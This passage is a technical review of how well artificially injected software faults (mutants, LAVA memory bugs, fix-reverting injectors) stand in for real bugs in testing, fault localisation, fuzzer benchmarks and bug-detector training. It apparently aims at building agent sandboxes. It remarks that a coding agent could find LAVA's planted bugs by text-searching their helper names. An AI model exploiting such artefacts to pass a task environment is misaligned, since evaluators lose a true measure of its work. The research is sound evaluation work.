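| Replaces an arithmetic operator | 396 | 2 | 3.98 |
| Inserts the keyword `super` | 976 | 0 | 0.04 |

The top operator's score is less impressive than it looks because all 18 of its mutants come from a mathematics library, where a wrong `+=` is a plausible mistake. One operator missing from the table had a perfect score, but it produced only two mutants, both for the same real fault. The operators that return a different value are more informative because they produced thousands of mutants. Allowing them to use constants as well produced five times as many mutants and lowered the median from 6 to 3. The operator that inserts `super` scored close to zero because its mutants rarely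 compiled.

The scores are ranks, so the means are only a rough guide. A mutant with a score of 8 is not twice as realistic as one with a score of 4. An operator's score also depends on how often its mutants compile, which reflects the quality of the tool as much as the realism of the change.

The share of mutants that score 10 also depends on the program. In the Closure compiler, only 57 of 6,061 mutants (less than 1%) did, compared with about 14% in two of the other programs. Closure has elaborate checks on its own internal data, and many mutants triggered them, making a large number of tests fail, often for reasons unrelated to the real fault. Someone who plants a flaw in software with many internal checks can expect most small random changes to cause an obvious failure.

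Gay and Salahirad suggest keeping only the operators with a high median score. In their data, a threshold of 4 would remove 81% of the mutants. They calculated this on the same mutants the scores came from, so the chosen operators might do worse on other programs.

### The dispute over test-suite size

A larger test suite tends to catch more mutants and more real faults, even if the mutants have nothing to do with the faults. Imagine a pool of 100 tests, of which five reveal a certain real fault. There are also many mutants, and five tests kill each of them, but none of those tests reveals the real fault. Someone now draws test suites from the pool at random. A suite of 10 tests misses all five revealing tests if they are all among the 90 tests left out, so the chance that it reveals the fault is

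1 − C(90, 5) / C(100, 5) = 0.42

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The same calculation applies to each mutant, so a suite of 10 tests also kills 42% of the mutants on average. With 40 tests, both figures rise to 93%. If the researcher mixes small and large suites, those with a higher mutation score will detect the real fault more often. But among suites of 10 tests, a high mutation score is no sign that the suite detects the fault.

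Papadakis and colleagues (2018) looked for this effect in 231 of the Defects4J faults. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. For each fault, Papadakis's team pooled the developers' tests with tests from two automatic generators. They then drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool, and another 10,000 of varying size. The correlation between mutation score and detection of the real fault was moderate to strong when suite size varied, but negligible to weak when size was fixed. They concluded that size explains much of the apparent relation, and reached the same conclusion in a separate analysis of four C programs.

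Chen and colleagues think that this method gives misleading results. Four of the eight also wrote the 2014 study, so they are partly defending their own work. Their most concrete objection is mathematical. A suite either detects the fault or it does not, and a correlation with such a yes-or-no quantity cannot reach 1. If a share p of the suites detect the fault, and the mutation scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

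r_max = exp(−z² / 2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.80 when half of the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 90% of them do.

One fault in the Closure compiler has a pool of 6,068 tests, 23 of which reveal it. A random tenth of the pool includes at least one of these 23 tests 91% of the time, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. For a random fifth of the pool, the same formulas give a detection rate of over 99% and a maximum correlation of about 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 is weak by the usual rules of thumb, but here it is the strongest possible. For 11 of the 20 suite sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used, most faults had a detection rate below 10% or above 90%.

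Chen and colleagues also object to holding test suite size constant. Size and mutation score rise together, so fixing one necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, and the statistics alone cannot show which is responsible. If developers write extra tests to kill mutants and those tests find real faults, the suite has grown because of the mutants, and removing the effect of size would remove part of the benefit of mutation testing. Developers also do not draw their tests at random from a pool or aim for a fixed number of them. Even what counts as one test is unclear, since a single test may contain one check or dozens.

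These are good reasons not to read the low correlations as proof of a weak relation, but they do not show that the relation is strong, because a low maximum is also compatible with no relation at all. The paired suites of 2014 are better evidence. The suites in each pair differ by one test, which developers were about as likely to have strengthened as added. Whether they had added a test was not significantly associated with whether the mutation score rose. The machine-written suites in the same study are more open to the objection, because their average size ranged from 21 tests for one tool setting to nearly 48,000 for another.

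*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) compares mutation scores with the detection of real bugs for test suites written by language models, holding suite size fixed. The correlation was weak among suites from the same model. Between models, using each model's average results, it was about 0.70 for suites of three or five tests, though a normalised version of the score showed no significant correlation. The plain mutation score may therefore help in choosing a model to write tests but help little in choosing among that model's suites.

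In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.31. Adding a test to a suite cannot lower its score, so the correlation must come from differences between the suites or the classes they tested. The study had no real faults to compare with.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the tests the same. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), which accepts that the mutation score is a contested measure, does this in its main comparisons, changing only how the tests determine the expected result. It also compares a suite of 4 tests with one of 81, and for that comparison it reports the number of mutants killed per test as well.

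### Evidence from bugs at Google

The studies by Just, Laurent, Gay, Papadakis and Chen and their colleagues all took their Java faults from versions of Defects4J, so they are not independent of one another. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* provides evidence from a different source, although two of its four authors, René Just and Gordon Fraser, also worked on the 2014 study. The researchers started with 1,765 recent fixes of high-priority bugs at Google, dropped 41 that they could not build and 222 that would have needed too many tests, and kept 1,502. About half of these bugs were in C++ and a third in Java. The selection did not favour small fixes, and the median fix changed 46.5 lines in three files.

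For each bug, the researchers made mutants of the lines that the fix had changed, nearly 400,000 in all. They counted a mutant as coupled if the tests missed it in the buggy version but caught it in the repaired version, which included the developers' new tests. A tool run before the fix could therefore have used this mutant to show the developers a gap in their tests. The researchers found at least one coupled mutant for 1,043 bugs, or about 70%, close to the 73% in the earlier study. Mutants that removed a block of statements accounted for most of the coupling.

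This sample gave almost the same figure, although two thirds of its bugs were in languages other than Java. The measure is generous, however. When a fix changes 47 lines and adds new tests, those tests may well kill a surviving mutant in the changed lines that has little to do with the bug. A developer who had seen the mutant earlier might also have written a test that kills it but misses the bug.

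The researchers inspected 50 of the 459 bugs without a coupled mutant. In 14 cases an existing operator was too weak, in 13 an operator was missing, and in 23 they could think of no operator that would have helped. Many of the missing operators would need to replace one name with another. The last 23 cases included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in higher-level specifications or protocols. Mutants can help check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

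Google also has records of how developers react to mutants. Its tool shows surviving mutants during code review, at most seven per file, and a study of these records covers almost 15 million mutants over six years. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed with each later edit, and the less likely new mutants in that file were to survive. The comparison group, which saw only coverage results, showed no such increase in testing. Projects chose whether to use the tool, so teams that adopted it may already have cared more about testing. The long-term figures also cover only tests and mutants, not the bugs that reached users.

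### Why a random mutant is a poor imitation of a real fault

The shares of 70% to 81% are the shares of real faults that are coupled to at least one mutant among many. For someone who plants a flaw, the share of mutants that are coupled to a real fault is more relevant, because it indicates how likely a given mutant is to behave like a real fault. The two shares can differ greatly. If 3% of the mutants in a class are coupled to a certain real fault, 100 mutants chosen at random have a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one coupled mutant, while a single random mutant has a 3% chance of being coupled.

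The measured shares of coupled mutants are about this size. Laurent and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of each operator's mutants were coupled to real faults. In Gay and Salahirad's study, only about 10% of mutants met the strictest grade, even on the lines changed by the real fix. This does little harm to mutation testing, which scores a test suite on all the mutants together and can tolerate many uninformative ones. But an agent sandbox may contain a single planted flaw, and its usefulness then depends on whether that flaw is a good stand-in for a real one.

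The low percentages may exaggerate the problem, because each study compares mutants with one known fault. A mutant that does not behave like that fault might behave like another that a programmer could just as easily have made. Nobody has measured what share of mutants resembles any real fault, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the set of possible real faults has no clear boundary. The figures do show that a randomly chosen mutant does not reliably imitate a particular kind of bug.

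A bug report can improve the odds by guiding where faults are injected. *IBIR*, which injects faults by reversing repair patterns, finds the 20 files in the program whose text is most similar to the report, then ranks the statements in those files. At each statement it applies the patterns that fit, starting with the ones its designers expect to be most relevant based on past bugs, and discards any result that does not compile. It does not need to know which line the developers repaired.

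IBIR's designers tested it on 157 real faults from two of the Defects4J programs. Under their strict definition, an injected fault is coupled to a real one only if it is detected by at least one test that reveals the real fault and by no other test. With five injected faults per bug report, IBIR produced a coupled fault for about 16% of the real faults. With 100, it did so for 36%. Random mutants from the whole program were coupled to less than 1% of the real faults, even with 100 attempts.

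The designers also checked whether the injected faults were useful for judging test suites. For each real fault, they drew 50 random suites containing between 10% and 30% of the program's tests. For 80 real faults, the suites that detected the real fault also detected significantly more of IBIR's injected faults than the other suites did. With random mutants, this held for 21 real faults. Differences in suite size probably contributed to both numbers, but the designers used the same suites for IBIR and the mutants.

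Most of IBIR's advantage seems to come from choosing the right part of the program. Across whole programs, the Ochiai similarity between an injected fault and its target averaged 0.166 for IBIR and 0.002 for random mutants. When both methods were restricted to the classes that the real fix had changed, the averages were 0.240 and 0.114, so IBIR's lead fell from a factor of about 80 to about two. A plain mutant in the right class therefore resembles the real fault much more closely than a mutant placed anywhere in the program, and the repair patterns add a smaller improvement. For nearly two thirds of the real faults, however, none of IBIR's 100 attempts produced a fault coupled to the real one. For the rest, only running the tests could show which attempts had.

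## Whether tools rank the same on injected and real faults

Injected faults could still show which of two tools is better, even if they behave unlike any known bug. Researchers can check this by running the same tools on injected and real faults and comparing the rankings.

### Locating a fault after a test fails

When a test fails, a fault localisation method ranks the program's statements from most to least suspicious to show where to look for the fault. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods and compared them mostly on mutants or on faults that students and researchers wrote by hand. The few real faults in these comparisons came mainly from Space, the small C program also used in the early studies of mutants.

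In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparisons for seven methods on both injected and real faults. They rewrote all seven in one framework so that differences in programming quality would not affect the results.

Five of the methods use coverage. They give a statement a high score if many failing tests and few passing tests run it. One of the five, Ochiai, gives a statement s the score

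failed(s) / √(F × (failed(s) + passed(s)))

where F is the number of failing tests, and failed(s) and passed(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run s. This is the coefficient that other researchers use to compare a mutant with a real fault, applied here to the set of failing tests and the set of tests that run s. Suppose two tests fail and both run s. If no passing test runs s, the score is 2/√(2 × 2), or 1. If six passing tests also run it, the score falls to 2/√(2 × 8), or 0.5.

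The other two methods, MUSE and Metallaxis, mutate each statement and rerun the tests. MUSE gives a statement a high score if changing it makes failing tests pass. Metallaxis does so if the change alters the result of failing tests, even if only the error message differs.

Pearson and colleagues started from 395 real faults in Defects4J. They mutated the statements that developers had changed in each fix, so the artificial faults were in the same places as the real ones. They dropped real faults that yielded no usable mutant, and those whose analysis had not finished after about 100,000 hours of computing. This left 310 real faults and 2,995 artificial ones.

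The table gives each method's average score, which is the faulty statement's position on the list divided by the number of statements in the program, so lower is better. In a program of 10,000 statements, a score of 0.04 means the faulty statement is 400th on the list. If a fault involves several statements, the score uses whichever appears first on the list.

| Method | Based on | Artificial faults | Real faults |
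|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | mutants | 0.0432 (1st) | 0.0753 (6th) |
| Op2 | coverage | 0.0503 (2nd) | 0.0476 (5th) |
| DStar | coverage | 0.0510 (3rd) | 0.0404 (1st) |
| Ochiai | coverage | 0.0514 (4th) | 0.0405 (2nd) |
| Barinel | coverage | 0.0562 (5th) | 0.0416 (3rd) |
| Tarantula | coverage | 0.0569 (6th) | 0.0429 (4th) |
| MUSE | mutants | 0.0781 (7th) | 0.2061 (7th) |

The method that ranked first on artificial faults ranked sixth on real ones. The researchers also tested ten published claims that one method is better than another. Seven held on artificial faults, but none on real faults. On real faults, the supposedly worse method was better in four cases, and there was no significant difference in the other six.

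The smaller number of real faults does not explain why the differences are missing there. The researchers averaged the results for the artificial faults that belonged to each real fault, which gave them 310 values of each kind, and the differences on artificial faults were still significant. But those differences were negligible for four of the seven confirmed claims. The researchers also tested 156 variants of the methods on real faults and found that the formula for the score, the subject of most earlier papers, had little effect on the results.

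Using mutants as the artificial faults gave an unfair advantage to methods that themselves use mutants. If the artificial fault changes `a + b` to `a - b`, one of the mutants that MUSE generates from that statement changes it back to `a + b`, and all the failing tests pass. A single mutation could undo almost none of the real faults. About 10% of the real faults also involved a statement that the tool could not mutate. Methods based on mutants have no score for such a statement, so it ends up at the bottom of the list.

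Metallaxis fell to sixth place partly because the comparison used average scores. It placed the faulty statement higher than Ochiai did for 168 of the real faults and lower for 124, but it did very badly on the faults where it failed. Ranking the methods from first to seventh on each fault instead gives Metallaxis the best average rank on real faults too. A programmer who reads only the first ten lines of the list might reasonably prefer it. The coverage methods were practically indistinguishable from one another on real faults by any measure of effect size.

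The researchers repeated the comparison using only real faults confined to one line, which should most resemble mutants. They again found no significant relationship between the two rankings.

### Deciding which tests to run first

Some test suites take hours to run, so developers want the tests most likely to reveal a new fault to come first. *Using Controlled Numbers of Real Faults and Mutants* (Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2018) compared a random order with four other ways of ordering tests. The simplest puts the tests that run the most lines of code first. A second, called Additional Statement, repeatedly picks the test that runs the most lines not yet covered. The other two, a genetic algorithm and a random search, try many orders and keep the one that covers the code soonest.

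The usual measure of an order is the average percentage of faults detected. For n tests and m faults, it is

APFD = 1 − (k₁ + … + kₘ) / (nm) + 1 / (2n)

where kᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault i. If the second of ten tests reveals the only fault, the value is 1 − 2/10 + 1/20, or 0.85. Orders that reveal faults earlier have higher values.

Paterson and colleagues drew 25 real faults at random from each of five Defects4J programs. They took mutants from anywhere in the same programs and kept only those that at least one test detected. The mutation tool ran out of memory on the Closure compiler, so the comparison covers the other four programs.

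The table shows how many tests had to run, on average, before one revealed the fault. The last two columns give the probability that the order from Additional Statement beats a random order, where 0.5 means that the two do equally well.

| Program | Tests run, real fault | Tests run, mutant | Beats random, real fault | Beats random, mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFreeChart | 703 | 499 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
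| Commons Lang | 819 | 611 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Commons Math | 1,462 | 816 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Joda-Time | 1,342 | 683 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

On mutants, Additional Statement had the largest advantage over a random test order in all four programs. On real faults, it had the largest advantage only in Commons Math, and in Commons Lang it did worse than a random order.

Paterson and colleagues found that mutants exaggerated the methods' success by amounts that varied with the method and the program. They point out that mutants could still have been used for comparisons if the exaggeration had been the same for every method. The exaggeration also grew when several faults were present at once. Additional Statement beat a random order with a probability of 0.85 to 0.96 when the program contained ten mutants, but only 0.36 to 0.69 when it contained ten real faults.

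The number of tests that reveal each fault probably explains much of this. On average, 57 tests revealed each mutant, but only three revealed each real fault. A test order that quickly covers most of the program will soon run one of the 57, but it is less likely to run one of the three early. This is especially true if the fault takes effect only on particular data, because running the faulty line is then not enough to reveal it.

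With 25 real faults per program, the exact probabilities are uncertain. The mutants also differed from the real faults in location and type. The gap might have been smaller if the researchers had put the mutants on the lines that the real fixes changed, as Pearson and colleagues did.

### How LAVA adds a vulnerability to a program

Security researchers need known bugs to compare fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs and look for crashes. Real vulnerabilities are especially scarce for this purpose. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) mentions a set of 14 well-documented ones that took about six months to assemble. The injector it presents can add a memory error to a small program, and produce an input that triggers it, in about 15 seconds.

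The injector first runs the program on a sample input and tracks which bytes of the input affect each value in memory. It looks for values that meet three conditions:

- The bytes behind the value have decided few or no branches so far, so changing them will not send the program down a different path.
- The value is a direct copy of the input or close to it, so whoever writes the input can choose the value.
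- The program holds the value in a variable at that point.

The injector measures the first condition by counting the branches that each byte has influenced. It measures the second by counting the steps of computation between the input and the value. A copied value has a count of 0, the sum of two copied values has a count of 1, and each further operation on the result adds 1.

The next step is to choose an attack point, a place later in the run where such a value could do damage. LAVA uses the arguments of function calls, such as the address to which a program copies data. Finally, it adds code that connects the value to the attack point. Here is an example from Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, before and after the change:

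```
memcpy(d, s, n + c);
memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n + c);
```

The function `memcpy` copies data to the address `d`. The variable `b` comes straight from the input, and the program has not used it in any branch. In C, a comparison equals 1 when true and 0 when false, so for almost every input the added expression is zero and the program behaves as before. If `b` equals the given number, whose four bytes spell "lava", the address moves by about 1.8 billion bytes and the program writes outside its own memory. A random four-byte value has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering this.

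LAVA then compiles the program and runs it on the original input, which should work, and on a copy with the four bytes changed, which should crash. The researchers tried 2,000 possible bugs in each of four programs, the largest with over two million lines of code. Between 10% and 53% of the attempts produced a working bug. From these rates, they estimated that LAVA could produce nearly 400,000 bugs in total from one sample input per program.

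Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues call these bugs realistic because they lie deep within real programs and ordinary input files trigger them. They had no standard measure of realism, so they made their own. They showed that the chosen values and attack points occur throughout a program's run, and that many bugs use a value soon after the program reads it, with little artificial code in between. These properties are useful for testing fuzzers, which must get through a program's normal processing to reach a bug. But the researchers did not compare these properties with those of real vulnerabilities, so their measures cannot show how closely the injected bugs resemble real ones.

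The source code is much less convincing. If the chosen value is not available at the attack point, LAVA stores it with `lava_set` and retrieves it elsewhere with `lava_get`. In one example, the added code copies four bytes of a buffer into a variable named `lava`, and a different source file compares them with a fixed number for no apparent reason. These names make no difference to a fuzzer that works on the compiled program, but a coding agent that can read the source could find the bugs with a text search. Renaming the functions would stop that search from working but leave the fixed number and a data flow that serves no purpose in the program.

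LAVA is also limited to injecting errors in which a program reads or writes outside the intended memory, and its designers did not expect it to produce mistakes in logic or cryptography. The code it added sometimes contained accidental memory errors, and the tools under test found some of them. The researchers had to remove these real faults and run the tools again.

Even in the first experiments, the choice of trigger affected which tool did better. The researchers tested a fuzzer against a symbolic execution tool, which treats the input as unknown and solves equations to find values that reach a given place in the code. When a bug fired on a single four-byte value, the fuzzer found none of the 12 bugs and the symbolic tool found one. When it fired on a range of about 268 million values, the fuzzer found 9 of 12 and the symbolic tool found none. The samples are tiny, but the fuzzer's improvement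 is what one would expect, since a wider range makes it more likely to hit a triggering value by chance and helps an equation solver little.

For a larger test, the researchers injected 2,265 bugs into four small Unix programs. Each bug fires on a single value. In five hours per program, the fuzzer found 16 bugs and the symbolic tool found 27, with two in common. This collection, LAVA-M, became a common benchmark, and designers of new fuzzers could report large improvements on it.

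### Eight fuzzers on injected and real bugs

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested whether success on such benchmarks predicts success on real bugs. Three of the five researchers had also worked on LAVA, so they had no obvious interest in criticizing it. They ran eight fuzzers on the four LAVA-M programs and 16 targets from Rode0day, a recurring competition in finding injected bugs. Most of the Rode0day bugs came from later versions of LAVA. The runs lasted from 24 hours to 28 days and used a total of more than 80 years of processor time.

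The fuzzers triggered 3,421 different injected bugs. The same programs contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

The result of zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the fuzzers could not have found many of the real bugs. Most of these need AddressSanitizer to be detected, which stops a program as soon as it makes an invalid memory access. Without it, the program may keep running. The experiments did not use AddressSanitizer because LAVA's bugs crash the program anyway. In tcpdump, which analyses network traffic, the 17 real bugs with known triggering inputs were in code that runs only with command-line options the competition had not used.

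The program `file`, which identifies the type of a file, allows a fairer comparison. One version contained 72 injected bugs and four real ones, two of which crash the program even without AddressSanitizer. The fuzzers found all 72 injected bugs but neither of those two. Bundt and colleagues found that the fuzzers had reached all but 13 of the 1,831 blocks of code that run when the four real bugs occur, but never produced an input that satisfied the conditions guarding those 13. In a separate experiment, much improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found a real bug, three of the four in total, but never more than one in a 24-hour run.

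In the database program SQLite, the fuzzers were much further from success. More than a third of the blocks involved in 14 known bugs remained unreached in every experiment.

The location of the bugs explains much of the difference. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's main path as the connections between blocks of code that a fuzzer typically discovers within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from this path, because LAVA can only inject bugs into code that its sample input runs. To reach either of the two real bugs in `file`, a fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions off the main path.

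The trigger also made many injected bugs easy to find. A fuzzer can use a dictionary, a list of values to insert into its inputs. Bundt and colleagues filled the dictionary with the constants in the compiled program, which included the numbers that trigger the simpler LAVA bugs. In 24-hour runs, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without this dictionary and 655 with it.

Another trick is to split a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons. A fuzzer that can tell when it has guessed a byte correctly then needs at most 4 × 256, or 1,024, guesses instead of up to 4.3 billion. Both techniques can also help with real programs, but few real bugs depend directly on four neighbouring bytes having one exact value. Real bugs more often depend on calculations with bytes from different parts of the input.

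To make the bugs harder, Bundt and colleagues had extended LAVA so that a bug could depend on three input values. One bug in tcpdump fires when

x × y − z = C

where C is a fixed number. The designers intended x, y and z to be large values that a fuzzer would have to combine. Some fuzzers found a much easier solution, setting y to 1 and z to 0, which leaves x = C. The dictionary already contained C. Even so, AFL found this bug only in the seven-day runs, after a median of about three days, whereas Angora, a fuzzer that tracks how input bytes flow through the program, needed about 100 seconds.

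The newer bugs were harder to find overall, but not by much. The median time to find a bug was about 60 seconds for the easier LAVA-M programs, 240 seconds for the easier Rode0day programs, and about three hours for the harder Rode0day programs, which is still well within the length of a normal fuzzing run. Bugs added by hand were about as hard to find as those from the improved LAVA, though the sample was small.

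One Rode0day program had 97 bugs placed just beyond the code that earlier inputs had reached, and the fuzzers found only one of them. This placement may keep bugs from being too close to the main path, but the injector had no inputs that triggered these bugs, so some may be impossible to trigger. An injector that follows a known input can prove that each bug works, but it places them all near code that is easy to reach.

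The real bugs in this comparison may also be unusually hard to find. Volunteers and companies had been fuzzing `file` for years, so the easy bugs had probably been fixed already, and those that remained were residual faults in Natella's sense. In a program that nobody has fuzzed, more of the real bugs may lie close to the main path, where LAVA puts its own. Bundt and colleagues restrict their strongest conclusion to programs that have had extensive security testing, though they note that such testing is common for software that matters to security.

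None of the eight fuzzers found a real bug, so the study cannot show whether they would rank the same on real bugs as on injected ones. On injected bugs, QSYM did best, finding the most in 10 of the 16 Rode0day programs. It combines random changes to inputs with equation solving, which suits bugs guarded by an exact comparison. Even on the same program, the ranking could depend on how the researchers summarised the results. In SQLite, Honggfuzz covered the most code by the median over repeated runs, and AFL by the mean.

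Bundt and colleagues advise against using LAVA-M and the easier Rode0day programs to evaluate fuzzers. They would still use injected bugs, because these are easy to produce, plentiful and useful for learning which techniques help with which obstacles. They recommend placing bugs further from the main path and giving them conditions modelled on those of real bugs.

### Other ways to obtain bugs for comparing fuzzers

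FixReverter injects bugs by undoing known fixes, much as SemSeed does for JavaScript. Its bugs take forms that programmers have had to repair, so they avoid the arbitrary numbers that LAVA adds, but FixReverter can only repeat kinds of mistakes that people have already found. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, object that faults modelled on past fixes favour tools good at finding past problems. They doubt that anyone could have predicted Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, from earlier bugs.

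Magma's designers take real bugs from a program's history and deliberately put them back into a recent version, as *HyperPUT* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) describes. Moving a bug into newer code takes a lot of manual work because the surrounding functions may have changed since the fix, so the collection stays small.

Restored bugs can also distort a ranking. Suppose a project's developers ran AFL before each release and fixed everything it found. Users would then report mostly bugs that AFL misses. A benchmark built from those reports would make AFL look worse than a rival, even if the two were equally good on new code. A project that replaced AFL because of this benchmark could lose a tool that had been catching many bugs before release. Görz and colleagues raise this problem and add that designers may tune a fuzzer to known bugs.

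HyperPUT generates whole buggy programs instead of inserting bugs into existing ones. It starts with a statement that fails when it runs, then wraps that statement in conditions and loops until the program reaches the desired size. For example, the program might check that one input is a palindrome, then that another equals a certain number, and fail only if both are true. Researchers choose the number and kinds of layers, so they can change one feature at a time and see which tools have trouble with it.

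Felici and colleagues used HyperPUT to generate hundreds of such programs and tested them with AFL and two tools that use equation solving. They report that some properties of the bugs, such as how deeply they are nested and how rarely they occur, are comparable to those in existing benchmarks, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees the bugs resemble real ones. A program consisting of palindrome checks around a deliberate failure is unlike ordinary software, so HyperPUT is better suited to explaining why a tool fails than to predicting how many bugs the tool will find in practice.

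Görz and colleagues propose using mutants to compare fuzzers, as testers do to compare test suites. Mutants can occur anywhere in a program, including places that no sample input reaches, and there are too many for a designer to tune a fuzzer to each one. But giving each of the 141,278 mutants they used in seven programs its own 24-hour run would take about 387 years of processor time for a single fuzzer.

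The researchers reduced this to about four years per fuzzer. They first ran the fuzzer on the unchanged program and tried the resulting inputs on the mutants, which eliminated those that were easy to detect. They then combined many of the remaining mutations in one program, choosing ones unlikely to affect each other, and ran the fuzzer on all of them at once.

AFL++, an extended version of AFL, did best of the four fuzzers evaluated. Its inputs reached 30.9% of the mutants and detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of all mutants. Most of the undetected mutants changed the program's results without causing a crash, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes could not detect them. With AddressSanitizer, AFL++ detected 34.2% of the mutants it reached. A benchmark of LAVA bugs would barely show this improvement, because those bugs cause crashes even without AddressSanitizer.

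Görz and colleagues report that 71 of 100 recent publicly recorded vulnerabilities were coupled to a mutation, based on an analysis of code patterns, and offer this as evidence that the mutants are relevant to security. The result suggests that the mutation operators cover many of the places and kinds of edits that matter, but it is not direct evidence about rankings. They rely on the coupling effect to connect the number of mutants a fuzzer detects with the number of real bugs it would find. Most of the real faults in Defects4J also had a coupled mutant, yet mutants of those same programs ranked fault localisation methods misleadingly.

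## Whether models trained on injected bugs handle real ones

Researchers also compare injected and real faults by training a model to find or repair injected faults, then testing it on new injected faults and on real ones. If the two kinds were alike, the model would do about equally well on both. Much worse performance on the real faults suggests that the model has learned something specific to the injected ones.

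A model trained on injected bugs may find fewer real ones because real faults are harder for any model, so a drop in its detection rate doesn't by itself show that the injected bugs are unrealistic. A better comparison is with a model of the same design trained on real faults. Suppose the first model finds 90% of new injected faults and 30% of real ones, while the second finds 40% of the real ones. Training on real faults recovers only 10 of the 60 points lost, so the other 50 must have another cause. A small drop doesn't prove that injected bugs resemble real ones either, because training on unrealistic bugs may still teach a model useful skills, such as interpreting a failed test.

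### Bug detectors on real code

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, studied three small mistakes in Python: using the wrong variable, using the wrong operator and swapping two arguments in a call. They trained CuBERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of code, on functions half of which contained a randomly injected variable error. The trained model was nearly perfect on new functions made the same way.

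The researchers then replaced the injected bugs in the test with real ones from GitHub. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, fell by 7%, and recall, the share of bugs found, fell by 56%. Finally, they added a large amount of correct code, because buggy functions are rare in real programs, and precision fell to 3%.

That last fall is mostly arithmetic. If a share b of the functions are buggy, and the detector flags a share r of the buggy functions and a share f of the correct ones, then

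precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The researchers' main test set for variable errors had 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. A detector trained only on injected bugs found 35% of the bugs there with a precision of 3.4%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct functions. If the test set had contained equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, its precision would have been about 87%. The fall in recall is better evidence about resemblance than the low precision, because recall does not depend on how many correct functions the test includes.

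To reduce both problems, He and colleagues trained detectors in two phases. The first used about 150,000 injected bugs of one type and as many correct functions. The second used real bugs in roughly their natural proportion, for example 626 real variable errors among about 119,000 correct functions. For comparison, they also ran the second phase with injected bugs in the same proportion. The table shows the results on real bugs.

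| Training | Variable errors: precision | Recall | Operator errors: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, half of the functions buggy | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both phases with injected bugs | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The last two rows have the same proportion of buggy functions, so comparing them isolates the effect of real bugs. With real bugs in the second phase, the detector found 46 of the 336 variable errors instead of 21, and 216 of the 491 operator errors instead of 29. Precision also rose. The detector thus learned something from a few hundred real bugs that it had not learned from 150,000 injected ones.

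The gain for operators partly reflects coding style. Python programmers are supposed to use `is`, not `==`, to compare a value with `None`, and the real bugs included such fixes. When the researchers inspected 100 of the detector's operator warnings on current open-source code, they found 6 bugs, 80 problems of style or quality and 14 false alarms. Variable errors are a better test of whether training on real bugs helps. Of 100 warnings about them, 50 were bugs and 40 were false alarms.

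A trained injector did not remove the need for real bugs. BugLab trains its injector together with the detector instead of choosing bugs at random. When He et al. tried this with another type of model, a graph neural network, recall on variable errors rose from 36% to 51%, but precision stayed at about 1%.

More realistic injection can still help. *Learning Realistic Mutations* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2022) used a language model to choose the mutations. On a measure of how well mutants reproduce real bugs, the resulting mutants scored nearly 70% higher than those used in testing, and detectors trained on them performed better. *How to Train Your Neural Bug Detector* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2023) compared training on real fixes, artificial bugs and mixtures of the two, using a new collection of 33,000 real fixes. The best training method improved existing detectors by up to 170% on simple Python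 bugs. Richter and Wehrheim expected further gains from more real fixes, but also from more code in which to make artificial bugs. The expected benefit of more artificial bugs agrees with the results for variable errors, where a detector trained only on real bugs learned to flag nothing.

### From template corpora to real vulnerabilities

Early vulnerability detectors often learned from corpora such as Juliet, a collection of short examples of known vulnerability types written to test analysis tools. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested several detectors on real vulnerabilities from two sources. About 9% of the sampled functions were vulnerable in the first, the Chromium browser and Debian's Linux kernel, and about 45% in the second, the video library FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU.

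The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). VulDeePecker and SySeVR were trained on simplified real vulnerabilities and on SARD, another corpus of mostly artificial examples.

| Detector | Trained on | Score its designers reported | Chromium and Debian | FFmpeg and QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues' model | Juliet | 84.0% | 11.2% | 37.7% |
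| VulDeePecker | SARD and simplified real code | 85.4% | 12.2% | 14.3% |
| SySeVR | SARD and simplified real code | 85.2% | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| Devign | FFmpeg and QEMU | 73.3% | 16.7% | – |

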